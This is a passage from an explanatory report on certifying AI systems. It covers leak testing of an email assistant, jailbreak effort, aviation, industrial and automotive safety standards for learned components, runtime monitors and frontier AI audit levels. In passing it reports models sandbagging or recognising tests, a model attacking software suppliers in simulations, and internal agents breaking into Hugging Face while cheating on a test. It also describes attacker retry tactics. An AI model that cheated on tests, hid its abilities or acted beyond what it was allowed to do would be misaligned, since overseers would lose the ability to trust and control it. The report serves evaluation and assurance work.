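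The 90 per cent prior confidence also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking how many similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of safety faults, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting such records. Once failures occur, the conservative method can also require more testing than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles even with 90 per cent prior confidence, while the classical method requires about 5 billion. Prior evidence is worth using, but a fourfold reduction in testing won't close the gap that Butler and Finelli described.

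### An attacker who retries

All these calculations assume that the test emails resemble the ones the assistant will receive. An attacker can choose emails that are rare in the test, and can try again after each failure. If each try has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep this probability below 5 per cent, attacks could succeed no more than about once in 19,500 tries. The laboratory would need about 58,000 trials without a successful attack to support that claim, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack it had sampled.

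Real tries are not independent, so 63 per cent could be too high or too low. An attacker who resends the same email may fail every time, while one who learns from each failure may succeed much sooner. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the email. Blocking a sender after ten failures would reduce the chance to about 1 per cent per sender, but an attacker can easily get around the block by opening 100 email accounts.

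OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of attempts to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If tries were independent, at least one of ten would get past Astra's refusals about 59 per cent of the time and past Sol's more than 99 per cent of the time. Astra is clearly better, but its refusals are not strong enough to rely on alone, and OpenAI adds separate classifiers and restrictions on suspicious accounts. OpenAI also retests Astra against attacks that worked in earlier rounds, which can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but attackers will look for new ones.

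### Measuring the attacker's effort

The alternative is to measure how much work a successful attack takes, as evaluators do when they score attack potential under the Common Criteria. For language models, the usual measure is the time a skilled tester needs to find a jailbreak, an input that makes the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests.

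AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long experts took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, into helping with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives figures for two kinds of request to a single model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic had people attack one of its own defences for thousands of hours.

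| Source | What the testers attacked | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes to succeed |
| AISI | System released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours to succeed |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours to succeed |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | Same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes to succeed |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Anthropic's defence against universal jailbreaks | Thousands of hours in total, across all testers |

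The last row isn't comparable with the others because it gives total testing time rather than the time one attacker needs. The figures also depend heavily on what the attacker asks the model to do. A vendor could truthfully advertise "5 hours" for a model that can be jailbroken in 10 minutes on everything except biology, so a certificate has to name the goal of the attack. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

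A single result is also a weak basis for a level. Suppose success arrives at a constant average rate, so that an expert is as likely to succeed in the tenth hour as in the first. One success after 7 hours is then compatible with an average time to success of 2.3 to 136 hours, at 90 per cent confidence. If testers spend T hours without succeeding, the average is at least about T/3 hours at 95 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n rule. Testing for 3,000 hours without a success would therefore support an average of at least about 1,000 hours.

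These ranges are only rough guides, because attackers learn as they work and differ in skill. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. The 10-minute attack was already public when AISI used it, which illustrates how much less time an attack can take once somebody publishes the method. Laboratories would need a continuing supply of people trying new methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's defence. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues had operational support for that work from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

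### Abilities that a weak test misses

Some claims are about what a model can't do. The vendor might say that the assistant can't write software to break into a customer's network, even if an attacker takes control of the assistant. To test that claim, the laboratory has to get the best performance it can from the model, which evaluators call elicitation. It might give the model better instructions, tools, or a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it work through a task in many steps.

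In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, two weeks of work on a better scaffold raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25 per cent success rate. A laboratory that tests with a simple scaffold and a small budget might therefore certify that a model cannot do a task when a patient attacker could get the model to do it.

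AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten runs are enough for tracking progress across many tasks, as AISI does, but certifying that a model can't do a particular task would take far more. The certificate should also describe the scaffold, the tools and the token budget, because a model that fails with one setup can succeed with another.

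### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well only because it recognises that somebody is testing it. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the test emails and never leaks in those cases. Only the other n(1 − r) emails provide evidence about normal use, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 test emails as tests, a run with no failures supports a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the run supports no limit. The laboratory usually doesn't know what share the model recognises.

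AISI reported in 2025 that models can sometimes tell tests from real use. They can also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when told to, although AISI had not detected a model doing so unprompted in its tests. This is reassuring only if sandbagging detectors work. On small models, probes that read the model's internal activity worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read only its output became less accurate on harder tasks. Both did worse on a larger model that was using tools.

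Concern has grown since then. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), by the US broadcaster NPR, quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote of AI models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

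Tests still reveal bad behaviour. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that always recognised simulations and hid its faults in them wouldn't produce that result. But a test could also overstate a model's bad behaviour if the model attacks because it recognises that the target isn't real.

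The email assistant is easier to test realistically than a general-purpose agent. With the customers' consent, the laboratory could replay real old emails and mix in its own hostile ones. It could then compare the assistant's behaviour with records from normal use. A large difference would suggest that the model was detecting the tests.

### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box audits are insufficient, partly because the evaluator can't examine a system's components separately. For the email assistant, separate tests could save a lot of work. Suppose the model writes a leaking draft for fewer than 1 in 1,000 emails, and the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those drafts. Leaks then reach customers in fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies.

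A laboratory testing through the ordinary interface would need about 230,000 clean replies to support that limit at 90 per cent confidence. If it could see the drafts and test the filter directly, it would need 2,995 emails for the model and 299 leaking drafts for the filter. Each result would have 95 per cent confidence, so both would hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

This works only if the 299 drafts are typical of the model's own leaks. If the laboratory writes them itself, the filter may catch all of them and still miss the paraphrases the model produces. Butler and Finelli raise a similar objection to running several separately written programs in an aircraft and comparing their answers. Engineers can't show by experiment that the programs fail independently at the very low rates required.

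A version of the model without its safety training could supply more realistic drafts, because it would leak more often. OpenAI has given AISI such "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed, to test OpenAI's biological safeguards. AISI could also switch off selected protections, examine unreleased safeguards and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. This access is much closer to what Casper and colleagues wanted than a customer account is, although OpenAI's list doesn't include the weights.

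Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes that auditors' access should deepen with the level of assurance and extend to training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. It suggests that only some of the auditors should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Such arrangements are starting to appear. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to an employee's, according to NPR. NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

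### An illustrative scale for the email assistant

The following scale is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any standard. It covers the vendor's first assurance, that the assistant never discloses one customer's mail to another. To reach a level, the assistant must complete both the stated number of replies and the stated number of attack hours without a leak, and the laboratory must have the stated access.

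| Level | Clean replies to a published mix of emails | Limit on the leak rate | Expert attack hours without a leak | Lower limit on average effort | Laboratory's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 1 in 100 | 24 | One working day | Email interface only |
| 2 | 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 120 | One working week | Also drafts, logs, server code and a switch to turn off the filter |
| 3 | 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | One working month | Also the weights, with permission to retrain the model |
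| 4 | 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,000 | One working year | Also training records, internal test results and staff |

The third and fifth columns give 95 per cent confidence limits, which assume independent trials, a judge that detects every leak, and a model that doesn't recognise the tests. The laboratory would have to estimate how far each assumption is wrong and add trials accordingly. The two kinds of testing need separate columns because an assistant could answer 299,572 ordinary emails safely and still leak data to an expert attacker within an hour.

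AISI's results suggest that an assistant relying only on refusals and a filter might fail even at level 1. This is uncertain because AISI did not test the task of extracting another customer's letter. The vendor would have a much better chance at the higher levels if the server withheld other customers' mail from the model. A scale like this would reward vendors for moving protection out of the learned components.

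Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. In four eight-hour days, one expert could complete the attack hours for level 1, but level 4 would take 188 experts. A team of 12 would need about three months for level 4. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

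## How do aviation, automotive and industrial safety rules grade learned components?

Safety standards for aircraft, industrial equipment and cars grade software by the harm its failure could cause. Engineers now want to use neural networks in these products, so regulators and standards bodies have had to decide the highest level a network can reach. In aviation, they have so far kept networks out of the top levels. In all three fields, engineers can rely on conventional components for the strongest safety claims.

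### Why a network can pass at level D

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, grades software from A, the most critical, to E. Level D covers failures with minor effects. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through the objectives to see whether a neural network could meet them at level D without any new rules. They concluded that it could, under these assumptions:

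- The network finishes learning before it flies and doesn't change in operation.
- The conventional software around it follows DO-178C as usual.
- Training counts as part of designing the system, not as part of writing the software. The programmers receive the trained network as a finished set of "low-level requirements", the detailed instructions from which they write code.

The last assumption matters most. A programmer can turn the trained network's arithmetic directly into code. The "high-level requirements" are then those people wrote before training, such as the minimum size of runway debris the network must detect. Level D requires tests against the high-level requirements but has no objectives for the low-level ones, so nobody has to explain the weights.

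| Objectives | At level D | At higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, version control and quality assurance | Achievable as they stand | Achievable as they stand |
| Accurate and consistent high-level requirements | Achievable, because people write them in ordinary language | Not analysed in full |
| Tests against high-level requirements, including abnormal inputs | Achievable with ordinary tests | Not analysed in full |
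| Tracing low-level requirements | Not required | Not achievable, because nobody can link weights to functions |
| Test coverage of low-level requirements | Not required | Not achievable, for the same reason |
| Test coverage of the code | Not required | Achievable, but says little about the network |

DO-178C also has a category for data files that change how a program behaves. A network's weights seem to fit it, but Dmitriev and colleagues classify the network as requirements instead. If the weights were treated as a data file, the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from it, which they consider impossible for a large network. Aircraft developers already write code from executable models in the same way. The network passes mainly because level D has so few objectives. The objectives missing from level D apply at level C, so they left the higher levels for later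 work.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to replace some of the objectives that networks can't meet. It introduced "learning assurance" in its first AI roadmap and expanded on it in the March 2024 second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The evidence must also show that the network meets its requirements, works on new data and is robust.

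Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, testing the parts and finally the whole. Durand and colleagues, whose runway detector appeared earlier, trace EASA's W-shaped process to a joint project with the company Daedalean. It puts two Vs together, one for learning and one for implementation. For the runway detector, the steps would be roughly as follows:

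1. The engineers define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the network must handle, such as types of runway, weather and times of day.
2. They collect and label images that represent those conditions, keeping separate sets for training and testing.
3. They train the network and test it on new images, repeating earlier steps until it performs well enough. This completes the first V.
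4. They convert the network into software for the aircraft's processor.
5. They test the converted network, connect it to the camera and other systems, and check the result against the original requirements.

The second V is necessary because conversion can change the network, for instance by rounding its weights to save memory. The network installed on the aircraft may therefore produce slightly different outputs from the one that passed in the first V.

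In this process, data partly takes the place of traceable code. If the network must handle wet runways, an evaluator looks for wet runways in the training and test images rather than for a line of code. Durand and colleagues want a separate quality or certification team to keep the final test images away from the developers. They would also include rare conditions and weight them by how often they occur in operation. This weighting suits runway detection, because nobody chooses the weather to make the network fail, but it would be a poor way to test resistance to attack.

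Opinions differ on how far developers must explain the network itself. EASA wants explanations that are useful to engineers and accident investigators as well as pilots. Durand and colleagues think certification doesn't require explaining the inner layers if the whole system performs well enough. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, disagrees, saying in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Interpretability tools can so far establish little about deep networks, so EASA will probably have to rely more on data and testing than on explanations.

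### How the required effort varies

EASA grades learned components on two scales. The ordinary assurance level depends on how much harm a failure could do, and the "AI level" depends on how much authority people give the system. At AI level 1, the system assists a person, who decides and acts. At level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At level 3, it acts with only remote supervision or none. A high AI level therefore doesn't mean that the system was examined more thoroughly.

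Every application needs a full initial analysis of safety, security and ethics. The depth of the remaining evidence can vary with both scales. EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be, because developers have little experience with the new methods and some of the evidence for the highest levels doesn't exist yet. The limits are stricter for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training examples.

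| | Aircraft | Air traffic management software |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale, most critical first | A to E | 1 to 4 |
| EASA's 2024 limit, supervised learning | C | 3 |
| EASA's 2024 limit, unsupervised learning | D | 4 |
| Limit in the draft ARP6983/ED-324, supervised learning only | C | 2 |

EASA also does not yet allow redundancy to lower the level required of the parts inside a learned component. In conventional aircraft designs, two independent parts that each have a lower level can sometimes meet a high level together. The restriction seems wise, because two networks trained on similar images may well make the same mistakes.

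### Where the aviation rules stand

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. The EU's AI Act leaves civil aviation, motor vehicles and rail largely to the existing laws for those sectors, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, so EASA has to write the corresponding rules for aircraft. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and bans learning during operation. Developers would have to train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled process.

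The proposal isn't yet in force. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposed amendment in a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported the same month that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules. Until then, the framework has no direct effect on the approval of individual aircraft systems.

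EASA (2026) announced a draft third issue of the concept paper that adds AI level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about the draft, describes a proposal to lower the assurance level by one for AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. This could encourage useful safety systems, but the level would then reflect a product's benefits as well as the evidence about its failures, so a buyer would need to know which products had received the reduction.

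The industry standard for learned components also appears to be unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, has been working since 2019 on the document, which is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE has also listed a later target of 31 December 2026.

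The draft covers only supervised networks that don't learn in operation, and developers can't use it if a hazard analysis puts the component above level C. It would allow level 2 for air traffic software, where EASA's 2024 limit is level 3, so a developer could follow the draft and still exceed that limit. The draft also leaves out information security, so a developer could have good evidence that a level C network works in fog but no evidence that it would still work if someone painted misleading marks on a runway.

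### Industrial equipment

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This recommendation covers only one of the many ways a factory might use a network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, therefore classifies both where the AI is used and how well engineers can assess the technology. The examples below use a hypothetical boiler whose safety system closes the fuel valve when the pressure gets too high.

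| Usage level | Role of the AI | Boiler example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network decides when to close the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network warns engineers that a sensor is wearing out |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A network helps to write or test the valve's software |
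| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A network adjusts the burner and may raise the pressure more often |
| D | Outside the safety system and separated from it | A network forecasts next month's fuel bill |

The report combines these uses with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and assess class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, the existing standards aren't enough, but additional methods can provide the missing evidence. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

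A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be class I, even if a program learned it from data. A network that recognises flames in camera images might be class II if engineers can define its conditions and test it thoroughly. A large language model that decided when to close the valve would probably be class III at usage level A1, and the report gives no way to justify that use. The same model could forecast the fuel bill at usage level D, as long as conventional engineering kept it from affecting the valve.

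Grading by both class and usage level is more informative than a single number, because the class describes what engineers can establish about the technology and the usage level describes how much depends on it. Neither replaces the SIL, which still sets the required reliability. But it matters who decides that a network is class II, since a manufacturer has a strong incentive to claim that its additional methods are good enough.

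Unlike the technical report it succeeds, which can only inform, ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a technical specification and can contain requirements. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. The requirements are the most important addition for certification, because an assessor needs them to certify conformity.

### Cars

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. The second kind is common with neural networks. For example, a network that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual costume may have no fault in its code or hardware.

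ISO/PAS 8800 has no grading scale of its own. The manufacturer starts from what the vehicle has to do safely and derives requirements for the learned component and its data. It then trains and tests the component, analyses the causes of its errors, and monitors it after sale. The manufacturer must also explain, in an assurance argument, why this evidence supports the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

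Suppose an emergency braking system can tolerate four missed images in a row but not five. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images, and the errors are independent, it will miss all five images in a sequence once in 100,000 times. But a pedestrian carrying a large mirror might cause an error in every image. The manufacturer therefore has to show why errors don't persist, or add another sensor that works differently, such as radar.

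ISO 26262 defines the levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. It also allows a manufacturer to split a requirement between independent components. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at ASIL B, or one component can meet ASIL D in full while the other needs only ordinary quality management. The second option lets a manufacturer use a learned component with no safety level if another component can prevent it from causing harm.

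### Giving the high level to a monitor

The most practical way to use a network in a system with a high safety level is to pair it with a runtime monitor and a simple fallback. The network does the difficult work, such as recognising a runway. The monitor is a conventional component that checks each output and overrides the network if the output breaks a fixed rule. The fallback then takes over. The monitor and fallback must meet the high safety level, but the network can meet a lower one.

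EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools in its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

Durand and colleagues use this structure for landing. Their network doesn't operate the aircraft's controls, and conventional subsystems limit and monitor its output. In their illustrative hazard analysis, failing to detect the runway is a level C failure with a limit of one in 10,000 approaches, and giving the aircraft a wrong latitude is a level B failure with a limit of one in 10 million. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, supporting the first limit takes about 30,000 approaches, which is feasible with recordings and simulation, while the second takes about 30 million. With the monitor,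 the network can therefore be tested to a standard it can realistically meet.

### A landing aid checked against satellite data

Suppose the network works out the aircraft's sideways position from the camera image, and a satellite receiver measures it independently. Let v be the camera's answer, g the satellite's answer and x the true position, all in metres. The monitor rejects the camera's answer if v and g differ by more than 15 metres. If engineers have established that the satellite position is never wrong by more than 10 metres, any answer the monitor accepts satisfies

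|v − x| ≤ |v − g| + |g − x| ≤ 15 + 10 = 25

The camera position can therefore be wrong by at most 25 metres whatever the network does, even if it has never seen a similar runway or contains a backdoor. An evaluator needs to check only the satellite receiver, a few lines of conventional code and the mechanism that triggers the fallback. The fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away using instruments that don't depend on the camera.

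But 25 metres isn't accurate enough for touchdown, because a typical large runway is 45 metres wide and an aircraft 25 metres from the centre line would miss it. Engineers could lower the threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. Suppose the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of 3.6 metres when both systems work properly, and the monitor makes 60 independent comparisons in the last minute. A 15-metre threshold would then trigger an unnecessary go-around on about one approach in 500, and a 7-metre threshold on about 96 per cent of approaches.

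The monitor is limited by the accuracy of its independent data. If satellite data were accurate enough to guide the aircraft to touchdown, the camera would be largely unnecessary. The monitor can rule out large errors, but avoiding smaller ones depends on the network unless a better sensor or a pilot checks the final seconds.

The monitor must also fail independently of the network. If the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these errors, the combined rate is one in 10 million, which meets the level B limit. But if 1 per cent of the network's errors come from a computer fault that also disables the monitor, the combined rate rises to about 1.1 in a million, 11 times the limit. In that case, running the monitor on a separate computer would help more than improving its code.

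A fallback has to be safe in the situation where the system uses it. An aircraft with enough fuel can usually climb away and try again. A car that loses its view of the road on a busy motorway has no equally simple option, because stopping in its lane may cause a crash.

### Outputs with no rule to check

A monitor needs a precise rule for unsafe output and, in many cases, independent data to compare the output with. Both exist for many physical quantities, but usually for only a few details in free text.

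| Output | Rule that conventional code can check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Position from a landing aid | Differs from the satellite position by more than a set distance | Go around |
| Speed of a factory robot | Exceeds the limit when a person is nearby | Stop the robot |
| Recipient of the assistant's email | Address doesn't match the customer's record | Hold the email for an employee |
| Order number in the email | Belongs to another customer | Hold the email for an employee |
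| Description of another customer without a name or number | None | Hold the email for an employee |
| Misleading advice about a refund | None | Hold the email for an employee |

The email assistant has a better fallback than a car because a late reply rarely does much harm, but it has no rule for deciding when to use that fallback. If an employee had to approve every email, the company would lose much of the assistant's benefit.

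The vendor could use a learned filter as the monitor, and it might catch many bad replies, but the high-level claim would then depend on the filter. Under aviation's current limits, neither the filter nor the language model could be certified above level C, and combining them in one learned component would not lower the level required of either.

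## What levels have been proposed for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Aviation's rules keep learned components out of critical roles, so they are of limited use for frontier developers, whose main product is a learned component. Other groups have therefore proposed new levels for these developers. Some grade how far to trust an audit, others which attackers a company could keep out, and others how dangerous a model's abilities are. Two schemes for ordinary AI applications instead grade the harm a failure could do and the quality of the developer's work.

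### Four levels of confidence in an audit

The most detailed proposal is the set of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers published in January 2026, alongside the launch of his institute, AVERI (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute aims to make independent safety audits possible and to run some pilots, but not to become the auditor itself.

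An AAL measures the auditors' confidence, not the company's safety, but Brundage and his colleagues mostly give favourable examples because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditors publish. If nearly every published report is favourable, buyers may start to think AAL-3 means "safer than AAL-1". A certificate should therefore state the auditors' conclusion next to the level.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Estimated cost | Expected to be ready |
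|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of a model, with and without safety filters; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
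| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, weights and training data; any process; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs from all computers, and buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the last two dates assume large investments. The proposal calls AAL-1 access "black-box", although this access includes the model's word probabilities, which Casper and colleagues count as grey-box.

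### What each level can detect

At AAL-1, the auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. They also try a limited number of attacks and ask key staff how the company makes decisions. They can find abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But they accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they would miss deliberate concealment, undisclosed models and abilities that take skill to elicit. They might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A better scaffold might still bring out abilities that the auditors missed.

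AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, attack the safeguards more extensively and use the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. They compare release checklists with what staff say happened. They develop a statistical signature of the model and check that the model customers use matches it, so that the company can't submit one model and sell another. These methods can reveal carelessness, cherry-picked results and departures from policy in the areas the auditors sample, but not problems elsewhere, secret training runs or sophisticated fraud. The auditors would typically report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure.

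At AAL-3, auditors can examine any part of the company. They review major decisions as they happen, study the models' internals, and use automated monitoring to detect unannounced training or changes in behaviour. The certification weakens automatically when something important changes. The auditors should catch most concealment and corner-cutting, but not hardware altered before delivery or deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment. They might conclude that they can see all major training runs and that the company's computing records rule out any undisclosed run above an agreed size.

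That size depends on how completely the company can account for its computers. Suppose it has 100,000 accelerators, which provide 876 million accelerator-hours a year, and it can account for 97 per cent of those hours in its records. The other 26 million hours are enough to run 10,000 accelerators for more than 100 days. Without further evidence, the auditors could rule out only secret training runs larger than that.

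AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and Brundage and his colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check an agreement on AI. Several teams, working independently of one another, inspect sites without warning, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, reward whistleblowers and hire people to attack the verification system itself. They should detect even fairly small hidden training runs and copies of a model running without safeguards. A completely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat them. In the example conclusion, hardware evidence and cryptographic logs confirm that the company has kept to limits on retraining models for dangerous purposes, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

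The proposal describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 looks optimistic, because it would require proofs of how the company trained its models, and full cryptographic proofs have so far been practical only for small networks. For now, Brundage and his colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

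### Why the audit covers the whole company

At AAL-2 and above, the auditors examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its individual models. Brundage and his colleagues want to avoid "abstraction errors", in which an accurate finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

Configuration drift is one cause. Suppose the email assistant's filter blocks any draft that scores above 0.5, and auditors find that it catches nearly all leaks. Customers then complain about delayed replies, so the vendor raises the threshold to 0.8. The model's weights haven't changed since the audit, but the filter now lets more leaks through. A new tool, rewritten standing instructions or a different filter can have a similar effect.

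Safe parts can also combine unsafely. For example, one assistant might be able to read confidential mail but not send anything, while another can send messages but not read the mailbox. Each is harmless alone, but if both can use the same notebook, the first may copy a customer's letter into it and the second may send the letter out. Auditors who tested the two assistants separately would miss this.

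The company may also have riskier systems than the one it submits, such as internal models with broader permissions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered those agents. The public product may also be secure while the stored weights are poorly protected, and a thief who took the weights could run the model without any of its safeguards.

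These are good reasons to audit a frontier developer as a whole, but a conclusion about the company doesn't replace a product certificate. If the vendor of the email assistant rents its language model, an audit of the model's developer wouldn't cover the filter or tool permissions the vendor added. The AAL proposal doesn't directly address companies that build products on someone else's model. A buyer would still need a certificate for the assistant, with a declared boundary like the one FIPS 140 requires.

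### How far audits had come by late 2026

Brundage and his colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. AAL-2 was supposed to be ready by mid-2026, but the outside work that summer was much shorter than an AAL-2 audit. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

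On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with AAL-2, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length.

| AAL-2 | Apollo's assessment of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| At least several months | Six people for four months |
| Some internals of key systems | Selected released and unreleased models, including saved copies from training |
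| Samples of logs and training data | Relevant training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour |
| Interviews in several departments | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request |
| Conclusions based mainly on the auditors' own evidence | Information from staff publishable only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently |
| Review of release decisions | Not among the four claims Apollo will assess |

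Those four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't make them do so, that they haven't tried to during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. On this one subject, Apollo's access seems close to AAL-2, and in some respects deeper, but this is not an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI as a company. A finding that Apollo can publish only with OpenAI's attestation also relies on the company's word, which is typical of AAL-1.

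The other three assessments are also narrow. METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for this analysis is OpenAI's researchers. That sounds more like technical help than an audit, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

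None of the four meets AAL-3, which requires continuous access to internal messages about safety. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

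Anthropic has promised Accenture employee-like access, which would let evaluators observe training and speak with staff. This is closer to AAL-3, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic considers the standards for access and reporting unsettled. If Apollo started when OpenAI signed, its four months would end in March 2027. AAL-2 therefore appears well behind schedule, and AAL-3 is unlikely to be ready in early 2027.

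### Security levels defined by the attacker

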